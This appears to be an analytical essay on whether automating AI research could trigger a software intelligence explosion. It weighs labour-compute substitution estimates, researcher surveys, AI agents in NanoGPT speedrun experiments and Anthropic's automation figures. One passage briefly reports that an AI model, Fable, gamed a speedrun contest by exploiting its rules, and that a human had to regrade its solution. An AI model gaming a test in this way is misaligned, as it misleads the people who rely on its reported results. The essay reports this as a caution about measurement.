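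If the weight on compute were 0.5, the value Davidson uses, the language-model estimate would rise to 0.95, almost enough for an explosion. But the weight could also be higher than two thirds. The lower end of Ho and Whitfill's range matches the $1 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on research compute in 2024, compared with $700 million on salaries. Epoch AI notes that nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates research compute from training compute, and estimates that it spent about $5 billion on the two together. Excluding the roughly 10% that went into final training runs, compute would make up about 87% of combined spending on compute and salaries. A thousandfold increase in labour would then make research only about 2.5 times as fast, even at an elasticity of 1. The 87% figure is probably too high, since some of the compute produced synthetic training data and the salaries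 may leave out stock given to staff. A similar check isn't yet possible for Anthropic, because the figures available to Epoch AI do not separate staff from other costs.

### Two estimates from 2026

Tadepalli's model divides AI progress into capability, meaning the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, meaning how much research a unit of compute yields on those tasks. An explosion occurs only if both improve fast enough. He drew the uncertain inputs 200,000 times from ranges based on published estimates, and an explosion occurred in 49% of the draws. He stresses that 49% is not the probability of an explosion. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the variation in the outcome.

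The compute in this model only runs automated researchers. Experiment compute "appears nowhere in the model", in Tadepalli's words. His elasticity of 0.61 describes how well some research tasks replace others, so it can't serve as an estimate of how well labour replaces experiments. The 49% therefore applies to a laboratory where experiment compute never limits research, which is a fair description if better software reduces the compute each experiment needs as fast as it multiplies researchers. If adaptation only brings σ to 1 and compute keeps two thirds of the weight, the efficiency returns fall to a third of their value. Even the top of Tadepalli's 95% range then falls from 2.52 to 0.84, so fewer than one draw in forty would still produce an explosion.

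Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a self-sustaining loop requires each point gained on the Epoch Capabilities Index, their measure of capability, to raise research effort by at least 15%. Research effort and software efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so they treat the returns to research as 1. Multiplying efficiency by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points to the index, which makes the threshold 1/6.5, or 15%, per point. They put the actual increase at 9% per point, based on Anthropic staff's estimate that Claude made them four times as productive while Claude models gained 16 points (the sixteenth root of 4 is 1.09).

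Both figures could be far off. Cunningham and colleagues list another estimate in which software efficiency grows tenfold a year. Putting that into their formula lowers the threshold to about 7%, which the measured gain already exceeds. However, they think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and it measures the productivity of staff, not of research as a whole. If labour has a third of the weight, making staff four times as productive speeds up research by about 60%, or only 3% per point.

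In the CES formula, the effect of 1% more labour depends at first only on labour's weight, so the elasticity of substitution does not affect the initial result of this test. The elasticity determines how that effect changes as labour grows. With equal weights and ρ = −0.4, 1% more labour raises the pace of research by 0.5% at the start but by only 0.06% after a thousandfold increase. A loop that passed the 15% test could therefore fail it soon afterwards. If laboratories fully adapted within months, the effect would return to 0.5% and the loop could recover. Neither outcome can be predicted from a single measurement of productivity, so repeated measurements would be much more useful. Cunningham and colleagues call the existing evidence on substitution inconclusive and suggest that laboratories run randomised experiments or, more cheaply, survey their research managers.

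They also discuss a compute bottleneck that better research methods would not remove. Gundlach and colleagues examined a 6,930-fold gain in the efficiency of language-model training between 2012 and 2023, and Tadepalli notes that only about a 2.6-fold gain was independent of the scale of training. Most of the new algorithms helped because training runs kept growing. With a fixed stock of chips, automated researchers might keep finding better algorithms but benefit little from them.

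Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories may have found algorithms of this kind because they were looking for them. A company that expects ten times more compute has little reason to improve small training runs. If their compute were fixed, researchers might instead develop algorithms that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Cunningham and colleagues do not estimate how long researchers would take to adapt in this way.

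## What AI researchers expect

Spending data cannot show how quickly laboratories adapt, but AI researchers know from daily work how much a shortage of chips holds them back. Several forecasters have asked them how progress would change with less compute, better colleagues or far more labour. Most of these questions do not specify a period after the change, so a respondent may picture the first week or the situation two years later, and the answers could be very different.

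### A tenth of the compute

Ryan Greenblatt did specify which he meant. In a forum comment, he guessed that researchers would work about 2.5 times slower with a tenth of the compute "after adaptation". He concluded that the pace of research is roughly proportional to

labour^0.6 × compute^0.4

This assumes a Cobb-Douglas function in which doubling both compute and labour doubles the pace. With an exponent of p on compute, cutting compute to a tenth divides the pace by 10^p. Setting 10^p equal to 2.5 gives a p of log10(2.5), or about 0.4, which leaves about 0.6 for labour.

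Greenblatt based his figure partly on "some poll questions" that he didn't identify. These may be two informal polls that Kokotajlo and Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, used to reach the same figure in *Takeoff Forecast* (2025). On Twitter, 185 people estimated how much faster their research would go with ten times as much compute, and the median was in the upper part of a range from 1.2 to 2 times. Six AI safety researchers answered the same question on Slack, with a median of 1.18 times. Their median estimate for a tenth of their compute was 60% of their present speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40%, or 2.5 times slower, because they thought frontier research depends more on compute. Neither question told respondents to assume that their methods had adapted.

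The change from 60% to 40% has a large effect. Greenblatt estimated that compute grows fourfold a year, labour 1.6-fold after an allowance for duplicated work, and software efficiency about 3.5-fold. After a correction that he accepted, these figures imply that each doubling of labour on fixed compute yields 0.9 doublings of software efficiency, slightly less than an explosion needs. With the unadjusted 60%, compute's exponent would be 0.22 and each doubling of labour would yield 1.4 doublings of efficiency, enough for an explosion. Greenblatt later thought that doubling efficiency might be equivalent to quadrupling labour, because better algorithms also make the automated researchers more capable. That would double both results. His exponents also give labour much more weight than the one third that spending data suggest.

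An answer about less compute does carry over to a modest increase in labour. If researchers think ten times as fast, they have a tenth of the compute for each hour of their own time. They then work at 40% of the usual pace per hour but have ten times as many hours, so research goes four times as fast. Beyond tenfold, the poll answer no longer determines the result. Every row below fits the 40% figure:

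| σ | Weight on compute | Pace with 10 times the labour | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 4 | 64 | none |
| 0.83 | 0.34 | 4 | 29 | 208 |
| 0.71 | 0.29 | 4 | 15 | 22 |
| 0.50 | 0.17 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

The Slack poll gives a hint about which row is right. Under Cobb-Douglas, people who would work at 60% of their speed with a tenth of the compute should work 1.67 times as fast with ten times as much, but the median answer was only 1.18. A CES function that fits both medians has an elasticity of about 0.63, not far from the manufacturing estimate. Six answers are weak evidence, though, and the gap could also reflect slow adaptation, since someone who suddenly receives ten times as many chips may not yet know how to use them.

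### Thirty copies of every employee

In March 2024, Forethought interviewed five current or former employees of leading AI companies about a scenario with 30 copies of each employee, all thinking 30 times as fast. The scenario was more favourable to fast progress than a software intelligence explosion would be, because compute for experiments and training kept growing at its usual rate and the copies ran on their own chips.

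| Researcher | Speed of one past project | Overall progress | Gain from using smaller experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times | 3 years' worth in 2 years, 10 in 4 or 5, 30 in 10 | 5% |
| 2 | 2 to 10 times | 5 years' worth in 18 months | more than from removing all bugs (1.5 to 2 times) |
| 3 | at least 8 to 11 times | 60 years' worth in 3 years | 10 times |
| 4 | 10 times | 3 years' worth in 0.3 years, 10 in 3 or 4 | "massively speeds things up" |
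| 5 | no estimate | 3 years' worth in 1 year, 10 in 1 or 2 | 15 to 20% |

The last column shows how little the researchers agree about relying on small experiments, one of the main ways to save compute. One of them pointed out that some techniques fail in small models but work in large ones. For instance, training on human ratings of answers may not have improved GPT-2, although it works with GPT-3 and GPT-4. A laboratory that relied on small experiments could have rejected the technique.

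The interviewers told the researchers to imagine that the change happened "starting today". Whenever a researcher named a bottleneck, the interviewers asked whether abundant labour could get around it. The researchers could therefore imagine new methods, but the interviewers did not ask how long those methods would take to find.

Two researchers' answers suggest that the pace of progress would change over time, but in opposite directions. Researcher 1 expects the first three years' worth of progress to take two years and the next seven years' worth to take another two or three, so the pace rises from 1.5 times the usual rate to between 2.3 and 3.5 times. Slow adaptation of research methods would produce this pattern, but so would AI systems that keep getting smarter. Researcher 4 expects the pace to fall from ten times the usual rate to about twice. That would make sense if the new labour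 quickly found the easy improvements and then ran short of compute.

The estimates for separate improvements, such as fewer bugs and better experiment design, are also hard to reconcile with the estimates of overall progress. Kokotajlo and Lifland calculate that the separate gains multiply to about 14 on average, while the direct overall estimates average about 5. They attribute the difference to great uncertainty and the short time the researchers had to think. The gains may also overlap, since a lab can't save compute by stopping a run early if better planning has already made the run unnecessary.

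### Better researchers

Between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster their company's research would go if everyone there were as good as its best employee than if everyone were as good as its median employee. The median answer was 6.25 times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland had expected 4 times. They attribute a factor of 3.25 to better choices of experiments.

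The survey question did not mention adapting research methods, but a company with the same number of better staff would need to adapt little. If the answers are right, good judgement can greatly increase what a laboratory learns from the same cluster. Davidson cites the survey in his note for Forethought as a reason to distrust elasticities that count only the number of workers. But the respondents may have overstated the effect, because a company's most admired researchers often have its most promising projects too.

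Kokotajlo and Lifland use these answers to forecast the effect of automated researchers who match the best humans, with 30 copies for each human researcher, working 30 times as fast. They estimate that researchers with a thirtieth of the compute would keep 22% of their pace, so working 30 times as fast would by itself make progress about 7 times as fast. They multiply this by 3 for the additional copies and by 2.5 for the higher quality, then reduce the result to 26 because copies lack the diversity of a human staff. A separate estimate, based on the interviews with five researchers, is 24, and because the two nearly agree, they forecast a speed-up of 25. They apply the full speed-up as soon as such researchers exist. Their median forecast for the next stage, AI researchers vastly better than any human, is about four months later, so even two months spent adapting research methods would noticeably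 delay it.

The AI Futures Project's model from December 2025 treats coding and judgement separately. It raises coding labour to the power 0.5, because each extra programmer working in parallel adds less, and experiment compute to the power 0.65, because extra compute also has diminishing returns. It then combines the two in a CES function with ρ = −0.155, or an elasticity of substitution of 0.87. The modellers chose these values largely by estimating what human researchers could do with ten times more or less compute, or with unlimited coding labour. Their 90% range for the speed-up from unlimited coding labour is 2x to 201x. They acknowledge in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) that only some of the parameters rest on data and the others are intuitive guesses.

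If unlimited coding labour made research 20 times as fast, which is about the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale, cutting compute to a tenth would slow research to 37% of its previous pace, close to Greenblatt's 40%. A thousand times as many coders would make research only three times as fast, so most of the acceleration in the model has to come from "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments. Taste multiplies the result of the CES function and improves as AI systems become more capable. With Lifland's parameters, there is a 38% chance that better taste alone is enough to make progress accelerate.

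This model keeps the elasticity constant throughout the takeoff, so it has no adaptation period. If automated researchers learned to run experiments with less compute, the model could represent this only as better research taste.

### Companies with slow employees

A thought experiment avoids asking about superhuman researchers by asking about slow ones. Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, compare three imaginary companies that each have ten million chip-years of compute in total:

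| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | today's median | today's mix after rapid hiring | the world's 100 best |
| Chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

AutomatedCorp's 50 years represent one year in which its staff think 50 times as fast. Greenblatt, who wrote most of the post, guesses that NormalCorp would match SlowCorp's total output in a tenth of a year or less. He argues that if losing so much labour slows research at least tenfold, gaining a similar amount should speed it up at least tenfold. His best guess is that AutomatedCorp would progress 20 times as fast as NormalCorp.

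He considers several reasons why the gain might be smaller than the loss, such as the difficulty of coordinating 200,000 workers, but does not think they change the result much. He also imagines aliens as slow as SlowCorp's staff, who could make the same comparison and would see human speed as a huge improvement. Anyone who expects little from a further increase would have to believe that the benefits of faster thinking happen to run out at about the human level.

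One commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* objected that SlowCorp, a hypothetical company, has little labour and also uses methods developed for companies with far more labour per chip. Each of its researchers has 625,000 chips and a week to find a use for them. The commenter argued that if researchers had always been this slow, companies would have automated much more of their experimentation and SlowCorp would do much better, but could not guess how much better.

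This objection also affects the alien argument. SlowCorp has 1/250 of NormalCorp's labour for the same compute, leaving quality aside. In Jones's 2003 function, with equal weights and ρ = −0.4, a 250-fold loss of labour makes research 57 times slower if methods stay the same, whereas a 250-fold gain makes it only 4.4 times faster. Once methods have fully adapted, research becomes 16 times slower or faster. The aliens would find the same asymmetry at their own speed, because their methods would suit that speed. Extra labour can therefore disappoint human researchers at first just because they built their methods around the labour they have, even if they are not at a special point in nature.

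Greenblatt's other imaginary company, which has OpenAI's resources but weaker employees who think ten times slower, raises the same issue. Davidson replied that it might have compute to spare, though he thought it could use the spare chips to search automatically through many designs. That would be an adaptation to scarce labour, and a company that had always worked this way would lose less from having slow employees. Greenblatt's exponents are meant to apply after adaptation. With those exponents, thinking ten times slower makes research four times slower, so the employees' lower ability would have to slow it by a further factor of 2.5 to reach his guess of a tenfold slowdown.

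In the comments, Greenblatt also suggests a way to adapt that needs no new research method. If only near-frontier experiments are informative, a laboratory could plan a smaller final training run and experiment at close to that size. He estimates that using three orders of magnitude less training compute would set the laboratory back a little over four years of algorithmic progress, which a much faster laboratory might soon recover. Another commenter found this plausible but doubted that experiments on models the size of GPT-2 could have produced tool use or reasoning models.

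### Opinions about the length of adaptation

Direct opinions about the adaptation period are rare. Davidson puts it at "days or weeks". The commenter who criticised SlowCorp's methods gave no number, but argued that outdated methods would probably not hold back AutomatedCorp because it has so much fast labour to fix them. Both offer arguments rather than survey results and treat adaptation as work that labour can speed up, but neither estimates how many experiments the new methods would require.

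Other surveys have asked related questions. Epoch AI interviewed eight researchers about the tasks that make up AI research, when AI might automate them and how to measure its ability to do so. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts and ten experienced forecasters how likely progress was to become more than three times as fast if AI matched top researchers by 2027. None of these questions required an estimate of how long a laboratory would need to change its methods.

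The agreement between the forecasts is weaker evidence than it seems, because a small group of people produced most of them and borrowed from each other. Greenblatt's exponents and Kokotajlo and Lifland's factor of 7 both depend on the 40% figure, which was adjusted from six people's answers. The interviews with five researchers inform another of Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimates, and Davidson cites their survey of eight.

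Researchers could give better evidence about adaptation by describing changes they have lived through. Someone who left a large laboratory for a university, for example, may have lost far more than 90% of their compute. They could say how long they took to become productive again and how much of that time they spent waiting for experiments. Suppose they spent four months thinking and coding and two months waiting. Researchers who thought 30 times as fast would finish the thinking and coding in about four days, but if the experiments took as long as before, the whole adjustment would still take about nine weeks.

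## Experiments on research with limited compute

AI agents can now carry out small research projects on their own, so an experimenter can multiply the labour on a problem while holding compute fixed. This was rarely affordable with human researchers. Such experiments can test whether extra thinking finds improvements without extra compute and whether results from small experiments hold for large models, both of which fast adaptation requires.

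### Agents in a training race

Many of the tests use the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a 124-million-parameter language model to a set accuracy as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Since May 2024, contributors have cut the time from 45 minutes to under two. Some of their ideas had large effects. For example, the Muon optimizer, a new rule for adjusting a model's weights during training, cut the time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes (*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, 2025).

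The first AI systems to enter the contest made much smaller gains. The system in *Aster* (2026) cut the record from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds in eight attempts by refining the low-level code that runs on the chips. METR (2026) counted four records by AI agents up to April 2026. Outside the contest, Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that its coding agent AlphaEvolve had cut Gemini's training time by 1% by finding a faster way to do a matrix multiplication used in training. Successes are more likely to be announced than failures, and such results are hard to compare with what human effort would have achieved.

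To make that comparison, METR (2026) started six agents from a record training time of about 86 seconds and gave each up to $10,000 to spend over five days on model calls and 32 H100s. METR then re-ran the agents' solutions many times to remove lucky results. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%, while two older models achieved nothing. For the newer models, each doubling of spending added roughly the same gain. By METR's rough estimate, human contributors need about $2,500 of labour for each 1%, and this cost has stayed steady. The two best agents were therefore better value than humans only up to a budget of about $2,300 to $3,300. METR compares such agents to apple pickers who quickly clear the lower branches but can't reach higher ones, so further spending yields little.

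Agents have improved since then. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models are quickly getting better at the skills AI research needs and that these skills are becoming harder to measure.

Another track of the speedrun fixes the model and data and counts training steps instead of seconds. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two agents that worked on this track for two weeks, using about 10,000 runs and 14,000 hours of chip time. The better one reached 2,930 steps, 2% below the human record of 2,990. Both agents relied heavily on ideas that human contributors had published, and they needed new human records to keep improving. In a follow-up with 18 models, Prime Intellect restricted access to this human work and gave each run eight H200 chips for up to about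 eight days.

The results on Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, a leaderboard, imply a starting point of 3,290 steps. They show how quickly returns fell:

| Model | Steps removed on the first day | Steps removed per day afterwards | Length of run in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 280 | 37 | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 245 | 66 | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 165 | 75 | 3.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 130 | 23 | 6.1 |
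| Claude Opus 4.8 | 110 | 81 | 3.0 |

Fable 5 needed more than a week to match its first day's progress. But the differences between models matter more for the dispute over compute. With the same eight chips, Fable 5 removed two and a half times as many steps on the first day as Opus 4.8. This is weak evidence for Greenblatt and Davidson's view that better researchers get more out of the same cluster. The models ran in different software, and some may have seen the contest's later records in training.

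### Tuning old code or finding new methods

A laboratory with plenty of labour and few chips should think longer before each experiment. METR's agents did the opposite, and experiments made up 70–90% of their costs in most runs. Two leading human contributors set 25 records between them and spent $3,000 to $4,000 each on chips, or about $300 per record. Their labour on the six records METR asked about was worth around $3,600 per record. One of them told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute," and they mostly tried ideas on a single chip.

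So human contributors already work in a way that suits scarce compute, at least on this problem. It is less clear whether agents would learn to do this. METR gave them 32 chips to use at any time, so they had little reason to save compute. METR blames its own set-up for much of the waste.

The agents also kept to a narrow range of ideas. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants of its solution, most of them combinations of the same few settings. The speedrun's maintainer would accept many of the agents' changes but described them as "mostly fiddling with knobs". On *NanoGPT-Bench*, a related test by Intology, coding agents recovered only 9.3% of human progress and used most of their compute to tune settings. When Prime Intellect required every idea to pass a novelty check, the agents produced plenty of new ideas, but none beat the baseline.

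More thinking alone does not seem to fix this. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) tracked agents that were improving language models after their initial training. On school mathematics problems, about 90% of the improvement came in the first half of the agent's token budget, and the remaining 11 million tokens added 2.1 percentage points. On harder tasks, the agents used extra tokens to refine their initial strategy, even when the task needed a different one. If automated researchers behaved like this, a thousandfold increase in labour would refine existing methods without raising the short-run ceiling much.

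Some agents did invent ways to experiment with less compute. Karten, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Prime Agent*, built software that lets an agent run its own calculations alongside the speedrun. Some agents used it to simulate a new optimizer on made-up data before starting a training run, which is the kind of substitution that Davidson expects. One model did this about six times as often per training run with this software as with other software. The final records were no better, allowing for noise, and such experiments were rare in some settings. Kimi K3, working in its developer's own software, ran three of them in 1,009 training runs. Prime Intellect saw one agent save compute in a riskier way, by stopping runs before the learning rate had come down. This can reject an idea that would have performed best by the end of the run.

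Changing how an agent organises its search appears to help more. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) let an agent rewrite its own harness, the program that decides what the underlying model tries next, and compared the first version with the last at $20 per run. On a test of algorithm design, the small model Gemini 3 Flash scored 1,858 with the improved harness, more than the much stronger Fable 5 scored with the original one (1,796). This is a small example of automated researchers improving a research method by themselves. The gains were smaller on machine-learning competitions, where Fable 5 did not clearly improve.

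*Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge et al., 2026) compared several harnesses under a tight compute limit. Each search started from a program that trains a 50-million-parameter model and could use 100 ten-minute training runs on one A100 chip, about 17 hours in total. The agents had to reduce their use of one resource, such as training time or memory, while keeping the model's accuracy above a threshold slightly below the original program's accuracy. The best searches with Opus 5 cut the time to reach the threshold from 600 seconds to 210, the number of parameters from 50 million to 13 million, and peak memory by more than 99%.

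Chen and colleagues count 32 distinct findings across the nine goals, and these agents did more than adjust settings. To save parameters, for example, agents had the model apply one block of weights eight times and learn a separate strength for each pass, which is close to an approach human researchers had recently published. Asking agents to save resources may therefore lead them to ideas they would not try when the only goal is a lower loss.

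The choice of harness also changed how much compute a given result required. With Opus 5, four harnesses cut the training time to 270 seconds, but they took 12, 39, 50 and 99 runs to do so. If the gap is not mostly luck, a laboratory could cut the compute needed for such a search eightfold just by switching harnesses, which takes very little time. It is harder to know which harness to switch to, because a harness that works well with one model may do poorly with another. AutoScientists, which coordinates a team of agents, ranked first with Opus 5 but fifth of six with GPT-6 Astra, partly because it stopped after an average of 30 of its 100 runs. Methods that suit one generation of automated researchers may therefore need replacing for the next, even if the ratio of labour to compute stays the same.

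A very simple harness, which tests one change at a time and keeps the changes that help, came second with both models. It beat a version that develops up to four programs side by side, which fits Trammell's argument that research gains a lot from building each step on the last.

### Forecasting large runs from small ones

All these experiments are tiny next to frontier training. They can only guide a laboratory if their results carry over, and there is a well-established reason to expect that some will. As researchers add compute, a language model's loss, or prediction error, falls along a smooth curve called a scaling law:

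loss = E + B × C^(−α)

C is the training compute, E is the loss that no amount of compute removes, and B and α are constants that researchers fit to their results. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured an α of 0.093 for small Transformers, the type of network behind most language models. With that α, ten times the compute removes about 19% of the loss above E. Researchers can fit the curve to a few small training runs and use it to forecast the loss of a large one.

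Settings need more care, because the best value in a small model is often wrong for a large one. The μTransfer technique rescales the network so that the best learning rate stays about the same at every size. DoReMi, which *αTransfer* (2026) gives as another example of the approach, used a model with 280 million parameters to choose the mixture of training text for one with 8 billion. Whole ideas can carry over too. Muon came out of the speedrun, and developers have since used it to train large models such as Kimi K2.

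Other tests give weaker results. *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) ranked ways of selecting training data on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, then tested seven of them on a 7-billion-parameter model. The top two swapped places, and the third fell to fifth. A lab using the small model to screen methods would have kept the best one for the larger model as long as it kept at least two.

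In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), some findings reversed when the agent moved from an image classifier with 5.8 million parameters to one with 22 million. For example, training on blends of two images went from harmful to helpful. The dataset changed at the same time, so model size may not be the cause. The agent kept its old settings without checking them until a human told it to check.

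Chen and colleagues found that the agents' ideas carried over to longer training better than their settings did. They took programs that agents had developed in ten-minute runs and trained them for an hour. After half an hour, the best program had reached its accuracy with 43% less data than the original program needed. By the end of the hour, the original was ahead. The agents had tuned the learning rate to fall almost to zero early, so their programs had nearly stopped learning. When an agent could choose ideas from all the searches and adapt them to hour-long training, it produced a model that clearly beat the original at the same size. But an hour is only six times as long as ten minutes, while a frontier run can use many millions of times as much compute as a ten-minute run.

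*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) points out that no number of small runs can settle whether a result will hold at a scale nobody has tried. It adds that most scaling laws predict pretraining loss, which is known to change smoothly. Researchers also need to know whether a change improves reasoning or tool use, and a small model may be too weak to show any difference.

### Gains that appear only at scale

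Gundlach and colleagues offer the most serious evidence against relying on small experiments. They trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters, removed improvements that researchers had introduced over the years, and measured how much more compute the models then needed. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. Together they made training 7.9 times as efficient as with an LSTM, the type of network that Transformers replaced. Multiplying the separate gains would have given a factor of 21.7.

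The advantage of Transformers over LSTMs grew with scale. It was about eightfold at a high loss, which takes little compute to reach, and 29-fold at a lower one. Extending the trend to the compute of 2023 gives a factor of 352 for early Transformers. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and data adds a factor of 3.7. In the revised version of the study, these two changes account for 88% of a 3,360-fold gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. Everything else contributed a factor of 2.6. (The 6,930-fold gain that Tadepalli discusses comes from earlier figures.)

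This implies that an idea that looks minor in a small test can be transformative in a large one, so a laboratory without spare compute might never discover its value. Laboratories could avoid this by comparing tiny models at several sizes instead of one, which is how the study detected the growing advantage. Such a series uses little more compute than its largest run. If each run uses a tenth of the compute of the next, all the smaller runs together add about 11%.

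The extrapolation is the weak point. If an idea's advantage grows as a power of compute, an error of 0.05 in the estimated exponent makes the forecast wrong by a factor of two over six orders of magnitude of compute. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that few people have studied how best to scale LSTMs, so better settings might shrink the gap.

Research on how to divide compute between model size and training data shows that careful analysis can replace some compute. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI used fairly small models to estimate how much data a larger model needs, and their estimate was too low. Later researchers traced the error partly to the models' small size, but also to leaving some parameters out of the count and using the same warm-up period for every model. Better analysis could have fixed the last two problems without more chips.

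The speedrun also casts doubt on the idea that progress at small scale is naturally slow. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10^16 operations, far fewer than a speedrun uses, about a decade of algorithmic progress may have amounted to a factor of 20 in total. Speedrun contributors made training more than 30 times as fast in two years on fixed hardware. Part of this speedup comes from importing known techniques and fitting the code to particular chips. Still, it supports Cunningham and colleagues' suggestion that laboratories found few improvements for small runs because they were not looking for them.

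### The least compute that adaptation can use

The minimum compute needed to test a new research method depends on how well small experiments predict the results of large ones. Suppose a laboratory's experiment cluster could complete its largest training run in three months, and comparing two methods takes 100 experiments. If each experiment has to use 1% as much compute as the largest run, the comparison occupies the whole cluster for three months. Faster thinking cannot shorten this, and neither can better software if useful experiments have to grow along with the largest runs. If experiments a hundred times smaller are just as informative, the comparison takes less than a day.

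The tests so far suggest that small experiments can discard most bad ideas but can't choose reliably among the good ones. Testing 1,000 ideas, each with 1% of the compute of the largest run, would take this laboratory two and a half years. Testing each with 0.01% and then retesting the best ten with 1% would take 18 days. This filter would discard ideas that look bad in small models but work in large ones, so the laboratory might quickly adopt a method that is good but not the best. It would also have to repeat the larger tests whenever a change in its models made the old results unreliable.

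### Measuring the elasticity directly

None of these experiments varied labour and compute independently, so none yields an elasticity of substitution between them. Cunningham and colleagues outline three ways to measure it. The most direct is for a laboratory to give its teams random amounts of research labour and experiment compute and compare their progress. The amounts need to be random because laboratories normally give the most of both to their best teams. This experiment would be expensive, so the second method uses AI labour instead of human labour. The third and cheapest is to ask managers how much more progress their teams would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

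In principle, a manager's three answers are enough to work out the elasticity, the weight on compute and the returns to scale. In practice a doubling is far too small a change. The table shows the pace of research at two elasticities, with equal weights and constant returns:

| Labour, with compute fixed | Pace if σ = 1 | Pace if σ = 0.71 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.41 | 1.38 |
| 10 times | 3.2 | 2.4 |
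| 100 times | 10 | 3.9 |

No manager can tell a 41% gain from a 38% one, and an experiment would need a huge number of teams to detect the difference. A hundredfold change in the ratio of labour to compute would separate the two cases easily. A laboratory could make this change by cutting compute to a hundredth and leaving labour alone, which would free chips. The team would keep 10% of its pace if σ is 1 and about 4% if σ is 0.71.

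AI agents also make it affordable to vary the amount of labour widely. *RSI Arena* (2026) gives every agent 1,000 hours of chip time and $300 of model calls to turn the same base model into a useful assistant. It compares agents on equal budgets. If the organisers gave one agent several budgets, say $30 or $3,000 of calls combined with 100 or 10,000 hours of chip time, they could estimate how well its thinking replaces experiments. They would have to check the results for cheating. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest in which part of Fable's apparent speed-up came from exploiting the rules, and a human had to regrade its solution.

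No laboratory seems to have published a randomised test of this kind. The closest thing is an informal observation by METR. When its agents went from one machine with eight chips to four machines they could use in parallel, they waited less, used up their thinking budget roughly twice as fast and tried slightly more ambitious experiments.

A single measurement would also fail to show how the pace of research changes as methods adapt. Suppose a team suddenly has 100 times the labour, and its methods follow Jones's 2003 function with the values used before. Its pace first rises to 3.9 times the original, then reaches 10 times once its methods have fully adapted. After one month, the pace is 8.7 times the original if the methods catch up at a rate of λ = 12 a year, but only 4.5 times if λ = 1. A researcher who measured the team with λ = 1 only once, after a month, might conclude that the elasticity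 was permanently low. Measuring every week or two for several months would show whether the pace was still rising, and how fast.

Easy ideas run out while a team adapts, which could hide the improvement in its methods. To separate the two effects, the experimenter could give a fresh problem to the team that has had time to adapt and to a new team with the same labour and compute but the old methods. If the adapted team is much faster from the first day, its methods have improved. Repeating the comparison after one, two and four months would show how long the improvement took. The manager survey could also include separate questions about progress in the first month after a change and in the same month a year later.

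## What AI laboratories and recent projects show about the speed of change

No AI laboratory has published week-by-week measurements of its pace after a sudden increase in labour. The closest case is Anthropic, where AI systems took over much of the research work in 2026 and an outside evaluator studied the effects. But the company's figures measure several different things. AI can take over a laboratory's coding without changing how it does research, and new research methods don't necessarily speed up progress.

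### How quickly AI took over the work

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that the company's model Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. On average, the share doubled at least every five and a half weeks. Claude models rated the work for this estimate, and humans still supervised the work.

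Coding shifted from people to AI earlier. The table shows how much code Anthropic's contributors produced. The first three figures come from METR researcher Kwa (2026), and the last comes from an Anthropic securities filing that Infobae reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026).

| Period | Code output per person | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Last quarter of 2025 | 2.5 times | 2021–2024 |
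| First quarter of 2026 | 5.8 times | 2021–2024 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 8 times | 2021–2024 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | over 45 times | 2024 |

The last figure covers engineers rather than all contributors and has a different baseline, which may explain part of the jump. Claude wrote most of the code by the end of 2025 and over 90% of it in September 2026. Alphabet reported in 2026 that AI generates half of Google's new code.

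Kwa estimates that researchers who produce eight times as much code get about 2.5 times as much research done, though some colleagues at METR disagree. The calculation assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else. Under Cobb-Douglas, a researcher's output then rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8. The result barely changes if coding and other work are harder or easier to substitute for each other. With an elasticity of 0.5 between them, researchers would code 23 times as fast, spend 17% of their time coding and gain 2.75-fold. With an elasticity of 2, they would code about five times as fast, spend 83% of their time coding and gain 2.9-fold. Kwa lowers the figure to about 2.5 to allow for wordier code and for code that hardly matters.

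The result is this robust only because the figure happens to be 8. If code output has really risen 45-fold, the same equations give a gain of 3.7 at an elasticity of 0.5, 6.7 at 1 and 12 at 2. Anthropic could narrow the range by publishing how its researchers now divide their time. Those data would still measure only how well coding replaces a researcher's other work, not how well labour replaces compute.

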